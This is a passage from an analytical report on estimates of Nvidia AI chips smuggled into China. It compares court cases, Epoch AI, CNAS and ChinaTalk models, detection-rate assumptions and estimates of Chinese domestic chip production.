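In November 2026, The Information published a larger allegation, too late for Epoch AI's database. It reported that Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive not related to Jensen Huang, had helped a network of companies move about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China since 2023. Outlook India's *Jensen Huang's Relationship Linked To $7.5 Billion Nvidia Chip Shipments To China* describes the chips as H100s, H200s and some A100s, and adds that Reuters could not verify the claims.

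Some of these chips may already be in the database. Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI* mentions $4.6 billion of chips imported through Megaspeed and another $2 billion routed through Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary. It is unclear whether the $7.5 billion includes those purchases. If it does, the 240,000 chips include Megaspeed's 136,000. Nvidia's first audit located 86,000 of those at Megaspeed's sites, so at most about 154,000 of the 240,000 could have gone to China. If the purchases are separate, all 240,000 could be additional.

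Reuters found a much smaller quantity in a Chinese central-bank registry of equipment that companies had used to secure loans and leases. The registry listed up to 764 AI servers and computing modules, valued at $270 million, at companies linked to Alice Huang (The Korea Times, *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 mil. in AI servers in China*, 2026). If each unit held eight chips, the total was up to about 6,100 chips, or 2.5% of 240,000. The registry covers only equipment used for financing, so the companies may have had many more.

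The records do not establish that any of these chips were banned. One filing lists 128 servers with 1,024 chips and a combined speed of 989 petaFLOPS, or about 0.97 petaFLOPS per chip. That is close to the H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic and more than six times what an H20 could reach, which suggests that these are full-speed Hopper chips. But they could be H800s bought before the October 2023 ban, so the filing does not show whether anyone smuggled them.

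### Singapore, Taiwan and the cases of autumn 2026

The Aperia and Li Ming entries come from one investigation in Singapore. Malay Mail's *Nvidia chip scandal* (2025) valued the case at $390 million. Epoch AI assigns $250 million to Aperia, a technology company, and $140 million to Li, who controlled a separate firm. Epoch AI's chip counts imply $25,000 per chip.

The main charges in the Singapore case are that the defendants made false statements to Dell, Supermicro and Asus about who would use the servers. Prosecutors have not accused them of exporting chips to China. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case* reports that preliminary investigations found that servers went from Singapore to Malaysia and possibly contained Nvidia chips. In July 2026, when the case was at the pre-trial stage, CNA's *Tech firm CEO charged with laundering S$38 million in bungalow purchase* reported that Aperia's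 chief executive, Alan Wei, faced 11 charges and denied them all.

New charges in November 2026 suggest that Epoch AI's figure for Aperia may be too high. Prosecutors charged a fifth person, Shi Bingjie, over 917 servers, worth just over $100 million in total, that two companies had bought from Aperia. Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore* notes that the authorities do not claim every server had Nvidia chips. The servers were worth about $110,000 each on average, but eight H100s at $25,000 each would cost $200,000 before counting the rest of the machine, so many of the servers probably had fewer or cheaper chips. If Aperia's other purchases were similar, converting all $250 million to H100s overstates the number diverted.

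Several newer cases are missing from the database. Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people in August 2026 over exports of Blackwell B300s to China. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* gives no chip count for that case, so the case cannot yet contribute to an estimate. *Four DOJ Cases Trace Nvidia Chip Smuggling to China* (Dennis, 2026) reports that American authorities arrested Greg Lui in October. His California company allegedly shipped servers worth $300 million to China through Malaysia. The charges remain unproved, but at the average price per chip in the Supermicro case, $300 million is equivalent to nearly 10,000 chips.

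On 15 October 2026 Malaysian customs officers found 30 AI servers, worth about $12 million, at Kuala Lumpur's main airport. Mint reports that the shipment was going from one Asian country to another without the required permit. The case is evidence of smuggling, but the seized chips should not be counted because they did not reach China.

The reported value of a smuggling case can be much larger than the value of the chips delivered. Alan Hao Hsu, owner of the small Texas company Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling in what news reports described as a $160 million scheme. That sum covered the H100s and H200s he bought or tried to buy. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth reached China, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. Epoch AI's entry of 1,776 chips for this case reflects the delivered quantity, so it needs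 little further reduction.

### Why Epoch AI's estimate is lower than the simple calculation

Epoch AI does not simply multiply and divide the central values. It uses a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws each uncertain input at random many times and records the resulting totals. The median result is about 530,000 H100e, and the 90% interval runs from 180,000 to 1.6 million. (Epoch AI then combines this with a separate estimate from the Chinese resale market to reach its published figure of 660,000.)

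The median is well below 900,000 because the simulation reduces the two largest cases before it applies the general 80% for accuracy. It draws the diverted Supermicro servers from a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion, and the diverted Megaspeed chips from a range of zero to 50,000. The effect is easiest to see with the midpoints of those ranges:

| | Alleged H100e | H100e at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
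| Supermicro | 141,000 | 106,000 |
| Megaspeed | 111,000 | 55,000 |
| Other cases | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Total | 282,000 | 191,000 |

Multiplying 191,000 by 0.80 and dividing by 0.25 gives about 610,000, which closes most of the gap. Doubts about the smaller cases, or draws that fall more often in the lower half of the ranges, could explain the rest.

Dropping the Megaspeed case would affect the simulation less than it would affect the simple calculation, because the simulation already treats half of the Megaspeed chips as doubtful. Megaspeed accounts for 55,000 of the 191,000 H100e, so the simulation's median would fall by a little under 30%, to somewhat less than 400,000.

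The simulation also makes a low total more likely than Epoch AI's text suggests. Epoch AI calls it "almost certain" that the true number exceeds 300,000, reasoning that undetected smuggling outweighs false allegations, but its interval for diversion starts at 180,000. If the simulated totals follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), which fits the published median and interval well, the simulated chance of a total below 300,000 is nearly one in five.

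### How much smuggling comes to light

The detection rate affects the estimate most and has the least evidence behind it. Epoch AI's main text gives it a 90% interval of 10 to 80% with a median of 25%, but a footnote gives 10 to 60% with a median of 24.5%. The simulation probably used the footnote's numbers, because a lognormal distribution with a 90% interval of 10 to 60% has a median of 24.5%, the geometric mean of the two endpoints. For 10 to 80%, the median would be 28%. Raising the detection rate from 10% to 60% cuts the estimated total to a sixth, which accounts for most of the ninefold spread in Epoch AI's result.

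Epoch AI bases the median partly on detection rates for other crimes, citing 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It considers these better comparisons than drug smuggling because chip diversion also involves financial fraud. It also points out that detecting a smuggler is easier than intercepting a shipment. Customs officers have to catch drugs in transit, but investigators who identify a chip buyer can go back through years of orders. In the Supermicro case, for example, the charges prosecutors brought in 2026 included purchases from 2024.

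However, a detection rate for fraud may measure the share of offenders caught, while Epoch AI needs the share of smuggled chips detected. These shares can differ greatly when a few schemes handle most of the chips. If investigators have found every scheme as large as Supermicro or Megaspeed but only a quarter of the smaller ones, the 252,000 H100e in the two large cases would need no scaling up, and the other 30,000 would become 120,000. After the 20% reduction for accuracy, the total would be about 300,000, a third of the simple estimate.

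If the report of 240,000 chips is correct, investigators had not found every large scheme by April 2026. If 50,000 of those chips are the Megaspeed chips already in the database, the other 190,000 are new, equivalent to slightly under 190,000 H100e because some were A100s. Even if nobody smuggled anything else, the database would have contained only 60% of the total (282,000 out of 472,000). Confirming the report would therefore count against the 80% in Epoch AI's text but fit the range in its footnote. Any of these chips that arrived in 2026 would weaken the test, because Epoch AI's estimate stops at the end of 2025.

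Adding the 190,000 new chips to the database also requires revising the detection rate, because the discovery of a large scheme raises the share of smuggling that is known. Dividing by 25% again would raise the simple estimate from 900,000 to 1.5 million. But if the total really was 900,000, it would have stayed the same, and the share known, after the reduction for accuracy, would have risen from 25% to about 42%.

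The way cases surface suggests that the detection rate may be low. The Singapore investigation began with an anonymous tip, according to The Straits Times. Official records reveal very little. C4ADS, an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found $13.4 million of Nvidia chips moving through Southeast Asia and India in trade records from 2022 to 2025, and $1.7 million in Chinese procurement records from July 2025 to January 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. The two sums together equal 0.6% of the $2.5 billion in the Supermicro case. C4ADS counted only chips named explicitly in the records, and smugglers have good reason to describe them as something else. In the Hao Global case, the paperwork listed "adapter modules", according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling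 $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025).

Delays in disclosure also lower the measured rate. Prosecutors date the start of the Supermicro scheme to around October 2023, about two and a half years before they unsealed the indictment. Investigators may already know of other schemes that are not yet public. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* reports, citing Bloomberg's sources, that US officials believe China has smuggled more than 115,000 chips. This is a lower limit, so it does not give the officials' estimate of the total.

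### Nvidia's view

In May 2025, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". The company now argues that smuggling is too small to matter. In October 2026, a spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that it was "a drop in the bucket" compared with the computing power China already has domestically (*Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*). Nvidia put the share of chips diverted in recent court cases at less than 0.5%. It also argues that China no longer needs to smuggle chips because of progress at Huawei, the country's leading AI chip designer.

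The half of one percent is presumably a share of Nvidia's worldwide sales. The $510 million that prosecutors explicitly trace to China equals 0.4% of the company's $130.5 billion revenue in the year to January 2025. The full $2.5 billion would be 1.9%, although the purchases were spread over two years. Nvidia's figure is therefore plausible under a strict reading of the court cases, but worldwide sales are the wrong comparison for measuring how much smuggling adds to China's holdings. The 29,000 H100e corresponding to $510 million equal 6% of ChinaTalk's legal total, and all 282,000 in Epoch AI's database equal 61%. Epoch AI estimates that the alleged cases amount to about a quarter of the computing power that China obtained legally or made itself. Court cases also leave out smuggling that investigators have missed.

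Nvidia and its critics also disagree about what counts as a warning sign. Officials told Bloomberg that Nvidia should have noticed that OBON had nowhere to put its servers. An Nvidia spokesperson replied that a startup's growth plan in a friendly country is "an opportunity for America", and that startups can use servers as collateral to raise money for data center space. That could explain why a company would buy servers before it has a building for them, but it cannot explain the dummy servers, which the conspirators needed only because the real ones were gone.

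The argument about Huawei is harder to assess from diversion cases, because they show what smugglers shipped but not how much Chinese buyers wanted it. Prices are a better measure of demand. In mid-2025, Chinese buyers were paying about 50% more than the American price for servers with eight B200s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips*. Domestic chips were therefore not a full substitute, at least at that time.

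## Estimating smuggled chips from sellers inside China, and combining the counts

Researchers can also count smuggled chips where they arrive. They estimate how many dealers in China sell restricted chips and how many chips each dealer sells in a year:

smuggled chips = number of sellers × chips per seller per year ÷ share of smuggled chips that passes through sellers

Smuggled chips can be estimated from sellers inside China because the sellers hardly hide. Shipping the chips to China breaks American law, but according to Epoch AI, selling them within China is legal, so dealers advertise online and talk to reporters. Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), an investigation by a computer hardware outlet, found that people in China regard the trade as "a market". Its reporters met middlemen who match buyers with suppliers, and repair shops that work on banned chips.

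### The CNAS model

Grunewald and Fist used this method in their June 2025 CNAS paper to estimate smuggling in 2024. Their Monte Carlo simulation covers two pathways. In the small-seller pathway, shell companies outside China buy modest quantities from distributors, relabel the chips and ship them to dealers in China. In the cloud-front pathway, a working cloud company in South or Southeast Asia orders chips in bulk from Nvidia or a server maker and sends some to China.

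| Input | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Small sellers: number of sellers | 38 to 150 | 75 |
| Small sellers: chips per seller per month | 17 to 1,000 | 130 |
| Cloud fronts: number of companies | 1 to 10 | 3.2 |
| Cloud fronts: chips ordered per company per year | 10,000 to 100,000 | 32,000 |
| Cloud fronts: share of chips sent to China | 40 to 99% | 63% |

The midpoints, which the paper does not list, are geometric means. Multiplying them gives about 118,000 chips a year for the small sellers and a little over 60,000 for the cloud fronts.

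The number of sellers comes from The Wall Street Journal, which found about 70 dealers advertising restricted chips in July 2024. Grunewald and Fist found a similar number and assumed the true number could be half or double that. The inputs for cloud fronts are closer to guesses. Grunewald and Fist counted about ten mid-sized cloud companies in each of four countries (Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam) and assumed at most a quarter would smuggle. They capped orders at 100,000 chips a year because larger orders tend to attract press coverage, and assumed a front might have to keep up to half of its chips to look genuine.

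The authors gave a 75% chance that only the small-seller pathway was in use in 2024, a 20% chance that both were, and a 5% chance that neither described what was happening. The resulting median is about 140,000 chips, and Epoch AI gives the 90% interval as 17,000 to 772,000.

Most of that median comes from small sellers, since the midpoints of their ranges alone give 118,000 chips. The median therefore depends heavily on how much a typical dealer sells, and the paper's range for this is questionable. Grunewald and Fist put the average in news reports at about 200 chips per seller per year, or 17 a month, but they use that average as the bottom of their range. If 75 dealers each sold 200 chips a year, small sellers would supply only 15,000.

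They went higher because a few large deals can outweigh many small ones. Reporters had found single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and the largest equals what 24 dealers would sell in a year at the reported average. But the authors acknowledge that journalists are more likely to hear about large orders, so the typical dealer may sell less than news reports suggest. They also expect their numbers to understate how difficult smuggling is, because they modeled the ways it could succeed.

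The low weight on cloud fronts looks doubtful in hindsight. The two largest alleged schemes uncovered since, Supermicro's and Megaspeed's, each involve a company in Southeast Asia that bought servers in bulk. If the model had treated both pathways as certain, its median would have been a little over 200,000 chips, assuming the inputs follow lognormal distributions.

### Online listings and interviews with dealers

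Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese websites in late 2024: the forum Baidu Tieba and the shopping sites JD.com and Taobao. They found 132 listings for restricted chips, 57 for servers and 75 for individual cards. Some sellers on Baidu Tieba stated how much stock they had. The average was about 1,200 chips for those selling servers and 400 for those selling cards. Applying these averages to all the listings gives:

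57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 = 98,400 chips

This is the source of the paper's statement that the listings imply a stock of around 100,000 H100s. The paper calls that figure patchy and likely unreliable, and does not use it directly in the simulation.

The listings could overstate the stock. Some are probably fake or offer counterfeit goods. One dealer can run several storefronts, and there were nearly twice as many listings as dealers. Two middlemen can also advertise the same chips, each hoping to find a buyer first. The claimed stock of 98,400 chips is implausibly large compared with the paper's sales estimate of 140,000 a year. It would last more than eight months at that rate, but the paper reports that buyers in 2024 received smuggled chips within weeks. Dealers may have advertised chips they could order as well as chips they had.

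The Wall Street Journal found 70 dealers but confirmed only the 25 its reporters made contact with, which is below the bottom of the model's range. If each of the 25 sold 130 chips a month, the midpoint estimate, together they would sell 39,000 a year.

Chains of middlemen create a similar problem for sales. If an importer sells 500 chips to a dealer who sells them to a data center, both can truthfully report selling 500, and multiplying the number of sellers by sales per seller gives 1,000. The CNAS model does not separately correct for this.

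Listings also miss the largest deals, because a company that wants thousands of chips negotiates privately. The Decoder's *Banned Nvidia AI chips worth over $100 million shipped to China* summarizes interviews by The New York Times in 2024. Several traders said customers often ordered 200 to 300 chips at a time. One showed evidence that a shipment of more than 2,000 chips, worth $103 million, had crossed from Hong Kong into mainland China that April.

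In written testimony to the House science committee, the policy analyst Gregory Allen described a larger set of deals. In mid-2024, journalists at The Information interviewed people in eight H100 smuggling networks, each of which provided evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. H100s in the large reported deals cost about $50,000 each, so at that price the eight networks would have sold at least 16,000. That is more than the 15,000 that 75 dealers would supply at 200 chips a year, which justifies using a figure above the reported average. However, this evidence is not enough to determine whether the typical dealer sold 400 or 1,600.

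### Sales contracts and public records

In July 2025, the Financial Times published evidence of larger sales. It found that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips entered China in the three months after Washington tightened its export controls that spring, according to Singh (2025), *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite U.S. curbs*, a Reuters story. The newspaper relied on sales contracts, company filings and people with direct knowledge of the deals. Reuters could not verify the report. Nvidia replied that building data centers from smuggled products was inefficient because it supports only authorized ones. According to The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee in December 2026 that he believed smuggling was taking place, but he gave no number.

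The $1 billion is an estimate. Export Compliance Daily's *$1 Billion of Advanced Nvidia Chips Smuggled to China Earlier This Year* (2025) quotes the Financial Times as saying the contracts showed shipments "estimated to be more than" that amount. Epoch AI converts the sum to about 24,000 chips, at roughly $42,000 each. It assumes that 55% were B200s, which makes the total equivalent to about 44,000 H100e. At that pace, China would receive 96,000 chips in a year.

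One company, Gate of the Era, accounted for almost $400 million of the sales. At $42,000 a chip, that is more than 9,000 chips in three months, about six times what the CNAS model's midpoint dealer sells in a year. A dealer survey that missed this company would have missed two-fifths of the sales the Financial Times found.

The trade and procurement records that C4ADS (2026) analyzed total about $15 million, only 1.5% of the Financial Times' figure. They cover 50 export shipments and 56 chips bought by Chinese universities and research institutions. The 56 chips cost about $30,000 each. If the chips in the shipments cost the same, the records cover about 500 chips in total. In 2024, C4ADS had found another $6.48 million worth in several years of government records, according to Tom's Hardware.

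C4ADS considers its findings almost certainly an understatement, partly because its procurement records cover only about six months. The records can also miss large purchases, because a private AI company that wants 4,000 chips has no need to publish a tender. Universities and state institutes do publish theirs, but their purchases are often small. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, for example, lists a state research institute that bought four A100s.

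Procurement records can also overstate smuggling. An A100 that a university bought in 2025 may have entered China legally before October 2022 and been resold since. The same applies to the military and government purchases that Costello (2026) traced for the data company WireScreen, which include A800s and H800s. WireScreen examined more than 3,800 records and identified a network of 374 companies, but that number includes buyers as well as intermediaries, so it is not a count of dealers. The records confirm that restricted chips are on sale across China, but they are a poor basis for estimating how many.

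### Epoch AI's version

Epoch AI extended the CNAS small-seller model to 2025. It kept the range of 38 to 150 sellers for 2024 but widened it to 20 to 200 for 2025, because there was less reporting on the number of dealers that year. It also kept the CNAS sales range of 204 to 12,000 chips per seller per year. For April to July 2025, when the US blocked the H20 and demand for smuggled chips rose, Epoch AI raised the upper limit to an annual rate of 40,000 chips per seller to account for dealers as large as Gate of the Era.

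Epoch AI also changed how dealers' sales vary, so that part of the variation affects the whole market and part is specific to each dealer. The CNAS model draws one average volume in each run and applies it to every dealer, so all dealers are large in some runs and small in others. Epoch AI chose a compromise because if each dealer's sales were drawn independently, large and small dealers would cancel out. With 75 dealers, total sales would then stay within about a quarter of their average in nine runs out of ten, which is far too precise for such weak evidence.

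Treating dealers' sales as partly independent raises the median total even if average sales per dealer stay the same. Under the CNAS range, the median dealer sells about 1,600 chips a year, but a few very large dealers pull the mean up to about 2,700. If one random draw sets the sales of all 75 dealers, the median total is 118,000 chips. If each dealer's sales are drawn independently, the total is close to 75 times the mean, or about 200,000. Epoch AI's model falls between these two, so part of its higher estimate comes from this statistical choice.

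Finally, Epoch AI allows for chips that end users import without a dealer. It assumes that dealers handle about 82% of smuggled chips, with a 90% interval of 57 to 96%. Dividing by 0.82 increases the total by 22%. The 82% share is also a judgment, based on the active market in China and on known diversion cases, which all involved middlemen, though a company that imports chips for itself is less likely to become a known case.

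The resale model gives a median of 700,000 H100e smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI's estimate from diversion cases, which scales up known cases using a guessed detection rate, was 530,000, with an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

### Merging the two estimates

Epoch AI combines the diversion and resale estimates into a single estimate of 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It repeatedly draws one total from each and takes their weighted average, with more weight on diversion.

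The interval narrows because the average is very low only when both draws are low. If the draws are independent, the chance that both fall in the lowest 5% of their ranges is 1 in 400. The chance that both fall in the highest 5% is the same, although a single very high draw can still raise the average considerably. The upper end of the combined interval is 5.5 times the lower end, compared with about nine times for diversion and ten times for resale.

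For a related reason, the combined median of 660,000 is higher than the weighted average of the two medians, which is about 600,000 with a 60% weight on diversion. Both distributions have long upper tails, so an unusually high draw raises the average by more than an unusually low draw reduces it. Epoch AI points out both effects.

Alternatively, the simulation could pool the distributions by picking one of the two estimates at random in each run and keeping its draw unchanged. Pooling suits a researcher who does not know which method to trust, because it preserves the full uncertainty of both. The table compares the results, assuming lognormal distributions and a 60% weight on the diversion estimate. These assumptions come close to reproducing Epoch AI's published figures.

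| Method | Median H100e | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging independent draws (as published) | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Averaging draws that always rise and fall together | 600,000 | 200,000 to 1.9 million |
| Pooling | 590,000 | 190,000 to 1.9 million |

Averaging the two methods narrows the interval only to the extent that their errors are unrelated. Epoch AI's methods share some evidence, since five of the twelve diversion cases also appear in its resale evidence. These five cases involve only about 9,000 chips, but they include the large deals that help justify the high end of the range for dealers' sales.

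The Financial Times' $1 billion figure may also overlap with the Supermicro case. The Supermicro servers that prosecutors explicitly trace to China allegedly went there during the three months the figure covers, and the newspaper repeatedly named Supermicro servers as popular on the black market. Epoch AI acknowledges that it cannot tell how many of the chips are the same. It averages the two estimates instead of adding them, so the overlap does not cause double counting. But a report that exaggerated the number of chips could make both estimates too high.

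Both methods can also miss the same chips, such as those a Chinese company buys secretly through its own foreign subsidiary. Epoch AI's corrections for hidden smuggling are separate guesses, but the same people made both with much the same reporting in mind. The true uncertainty is therefore wider than Epoch AI's published interval, and 200,000 to 1.9 million H100e is a more cautious range.

### Comparing CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI

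ChinaTalk used the CNAS estimate for 2024 and ran its own Monte Carlo simulation for 2025. Epoch AI added the two estimates to get the ChinaTalk chip total, and compiled most of the figures. The table gives medians, with 90% intervals in parentheses.

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | – | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
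| Chips, both years | – | 378,000 (191,000–1.01 million) | 466,000 (211,000–1.09 million) |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 140,000 (taken from CNAS) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| H100e, 2025 | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |
| H100e, both years | – | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

The estimates for each year differ by about 25 to 30% in the number of chips and by more than 50% in H100e. Epoch AI emphasizes the mix of chips to explain the wider gap in H100e. For 2024, it assumes 83% of smuggled chips were H100s or H200s and the rest mostly A100s, while the CNAS figures imply about 67%. For 2025, it assumes about half were B200s or B300s. ChinaTalk's figures work out to 1.44 H100e per chip, which would mean fewer than a third were B200s or B300s.

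But the number of chips matters about as much. Multiplying Epoch AI's 280,000 chips for 2025 by ChinaTalk's 1.44 H100e per chip gives about 404,000 H100e. So the larger number of chips accounts for about 92,000 of the 168,000 H100e difference between the two estimates, and the newer mix of chips accounts for the other 76,000. For 2024, the number of chips accounts for 25,000 of the 56,000 H100e difference between CNAS and Epoch AI, and the mix accounts for 31,000.

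ChinaTalk's total is probably slightly too high. It counts the 140,000 chips in the CNAS estimate as 140,000 H100e, on the grounds that smugglers had little reason to bother with older models. But the CNAS figures imply that a third of the chips were A100s. If so, the 140,000 chips were equivalent to only about 103,000 H100e, and ChinaTalk's two-year total should be about 415,000 H100e.

ChinaTalk also obtained its two-year interval by adding the ends of the annual ones. The lower end is 17,500 plus 176,000, or 193,500, and the upper end is 780,000 plus 565,000, or 1,345,000. This assumes that the errors for 2024 and 2025 move together, so that if one year's estimate is far too high, the other's is too. Epoch AI's averaging assumes that the errors in its two methods do not move together. The final intervals are therefore similarly wide partly by coincidence.

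The agreement among the medians is also weaker support than it seems, because ChinaTalk used the CNAS result for 2024 and Epoch AI built its resale model on CNAS inputs. All three relied on many of the same news reports.

A single case raised ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 by 30%. The median was 240,000 H100e until the Supermicro charges became public in March 2026. ChinaTalk then raised its lower bound, which increased the median by 72,000. Raising the lower bound makes sense, since the case suggested that smugglers could operate on a larger scale than anyone had documented. But a model that covers undetected smuggling should already allow for schemes that nobody has found, so the total need not rise by the size of each newly discovered case.

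### Earlier forecasts and newer figures

An early forecast of chip smuggling now looks too low. In *AI chip smuggling into China*, Grunewald and Aird (2023) expected smugglers to bring in hundreds of chips that year. They forecast that smugglers aiming for large quantities could bring in a median of 5,500 chips in 2025, with a 95% interval of 150 to 200,000. In the Supermicro case alone, the servers that prosecutors trace to China would contain about 16,000 chips, almost three times that median, and allegedly arrived within a few weeks.

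The forecast for 2024 was also low. In CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), Fist and Grunewald expected a determined effort to bring in thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year. They later summarized their forecast for 2024 as a 50% chance of more than 12,500 chips if smugglers made such an effort. Their 2025 estimate for 2024 was eleven times that number. This comparison is an imperfect test of the forecast, because both figures are estimates by the same people. But the eight networks in Allen's testimony would have smuggled more than 12,500 chips by mid-2024 if their documents were genuine.

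The 2023 research erred most on small sellers. Grunewald and Aird expected shell companies making small purchases to bring in 1,500 chips in 2025 and cloud fronts to bring in 14,000. The later CNAS model's midpoint estimates for 2024 are 118,000 chips from small sellers, about 80 times the earlier figure, and a little over 60,000 from cloud fronts, about four times. By then, reporters had interviewed many dealers but had uncovered little about bulk buyers. The estimate therefore rose most for the sellers with the most new evidence, who may not have done most of the smuggling.

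Two senior officials from the Biden administration put the number of banned Nvidia chips in China at about 25,000, according to a Bloomberg report that Tom's Hardware relayed in July 2025. That is less than a fifth of the CNAS median for 2024 alone.

The semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis gives the highest estimate. In November 2026, it estimated that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware had reached China, excluding China-specific models such as the H20 and H800. SemiAnalysis did not publish a chip count, but Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* divides the total power by each chip's rated consumption. This gives 2.1 million chips if all were H200s (700 watts each) or 1.5 million if all were B200s (1,000 watts each). These counts equal 2.1 million and about 3.8 million H100e, respectively, both above the top of Epoch AI's interval.

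The conversion probably exaggerates the difference. A data center also powers other processors, network equipment and cooling, which can roughly double the electricity needed per chip. If SemiAnalysis included that electricity, its figure would correspond to about 1.1 million H100e in H200s or 1.9 million in B200s. The SemiAnalysis figure also covers most of 2026, while Epoch AI's estimate stops at the end of 2025.

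## Adding up a national total and checking it by other methods

In April 2026, ChinaTalk combined its counts of legal and smuggled chips with estimates of the chips that Chinese companies design themselves and those they rent abroad.

| Source | Median H100e | 90% interval | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal foreign chips | 463,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.35 million | 16% |
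| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | 100% |

Only the first three rows are holdings, and they add up to about 1.8 million H100e. This is also, by coincidence, the lower bound of the interval for the total. Using Epoch AI's larger smuggling estimate of 660,000 would raise holdings to 2.0 million.

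ChinaTalk's interval for the total runs from about the sum of the four ranges' lower ends to about the sum of their upper ends. Adding the ranges this way assumes that the four estimates are all too high or all too low together. If their errors were unrelated, the interval would narrow to roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million.

Some errors may offset each other. Nvidia chips that Megaspeed bought count as rented if they are still in Malaysia and as smuggled if they went to China. Putting them in the wrong category makes one figure too high and the other too low by the same amount, so the total is still right, but counting them in both categories makes the total too high.

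### Chinese-made chips

ChinaTalk estimated Chinese production from company reports and from Epoch AI's data on Huawei.

| Maker | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei (Ascend 910C) | 650,000 | 499,000 |
| Huawei (Ascend 910B) | 600,000 | 202,000 |
| Alibaba (T-Head) | 470,000 | 70,500 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 |
| Baidu (Kunlunxin) | 200,000 | 25,800 |
| Five smaller makers | 195,000 | 36,700 |
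| Total | 2.4 million | 904,000 |

Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the H100e. The figures for some of the smaller makers stop around mid-2025, so they were out of date by April 2026, but doubling them would add only 4% to the total.

The conversion rate for the 910C matters much more. ChinaTalk counts the chip as 0.77 of an H100, five times as much as an H20. But a few weeks later, its article on unequal compute described the 910C as slightly worse than the H20 for training. If a 910C did only as much useful training work as an H20, which is worth about 0.225 of an H100 on Grunewald and Fist's assumptions, the 650,000 chips would equal 146,000 H100e instead of 499,000. Chinese-made chips would then total about 550,000 H100e, just below the bottom of ChinaTalk's range. The 0.77 is a ratio of peak speeds, which Epoch AI also thinks overstate the performance of Huawei's chips,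 because Huawei's software is far less mature than Nvidia's.

"Chinese-made" is also imprecise. A teardown of the 910C, cited by Epoch AI, found processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic) from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei stockpiled and smuggled large quantities of both in 2024 and 2025. In ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, the former White House official Chris McGuire said that China had illicitly made millions of chips at TSMC. Chips with foreign parts belong in a count of China's holdings, but they are weak evidence of how many chips China could make alone.

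In 2025 the US Commerce Department estimated that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could produce only 200,000 Ascend 910Cs, according to City Journal's *Trump's Misguided Chips Deal With China*. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascend chips of all types that year. Both estimates could be right if most of Huawei's dies came from TSMC or went into other models.

Production has since grown. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100e, which is almost the total for Chinese-made chips in ChinaTalk's April count. High-bandwidth memory limits production, so Epoch AI based its estimate on the memory available for each model. It expects 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, which use a slower and more plentiful kind of memory; 430,000 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory; and 320,000 Ascend 950DTs, a quarter of them with smuggled memory.

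Much of the gap between Epoch AI's estimate and a lower one from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, may come from the choice of unit. Hudson Institute quotes IFP's estimate that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026. If a B300 counts as 2.5 H100s, like a B200, that is 155,000 to 400,000 H100e, less than half of Epoch AI's figure. But the B300 is especially fast in 4-bit arithmetic, at 13.5 petaFLOPS against 2 for an Ascend 950. Measured that way, Epoch AI's 1.07 million Ascend 950s equal about 160,000 B300s, the top of IFP's range.

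Counts of accelerator cards may also differ because they include different products. China AI Dispatch reports that, according to the market research firm IDC, Chinese buyers bought about 4 million AI accelerator cards in 2025, 55% of them from Nvidia. That would be 2.2 million Nvidia cards in one year, more than all the legal Nvidia chips ChinaTalk counted since 2020, even though Washington blocked the H20 in April 2025. IDC presumably includes weaker graphics cards. Its figure for Cambricon, about 116,000 in 2025, fits reasonably well with ChinaTalk's total of 170,000 to date.

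### Chips rented abroad

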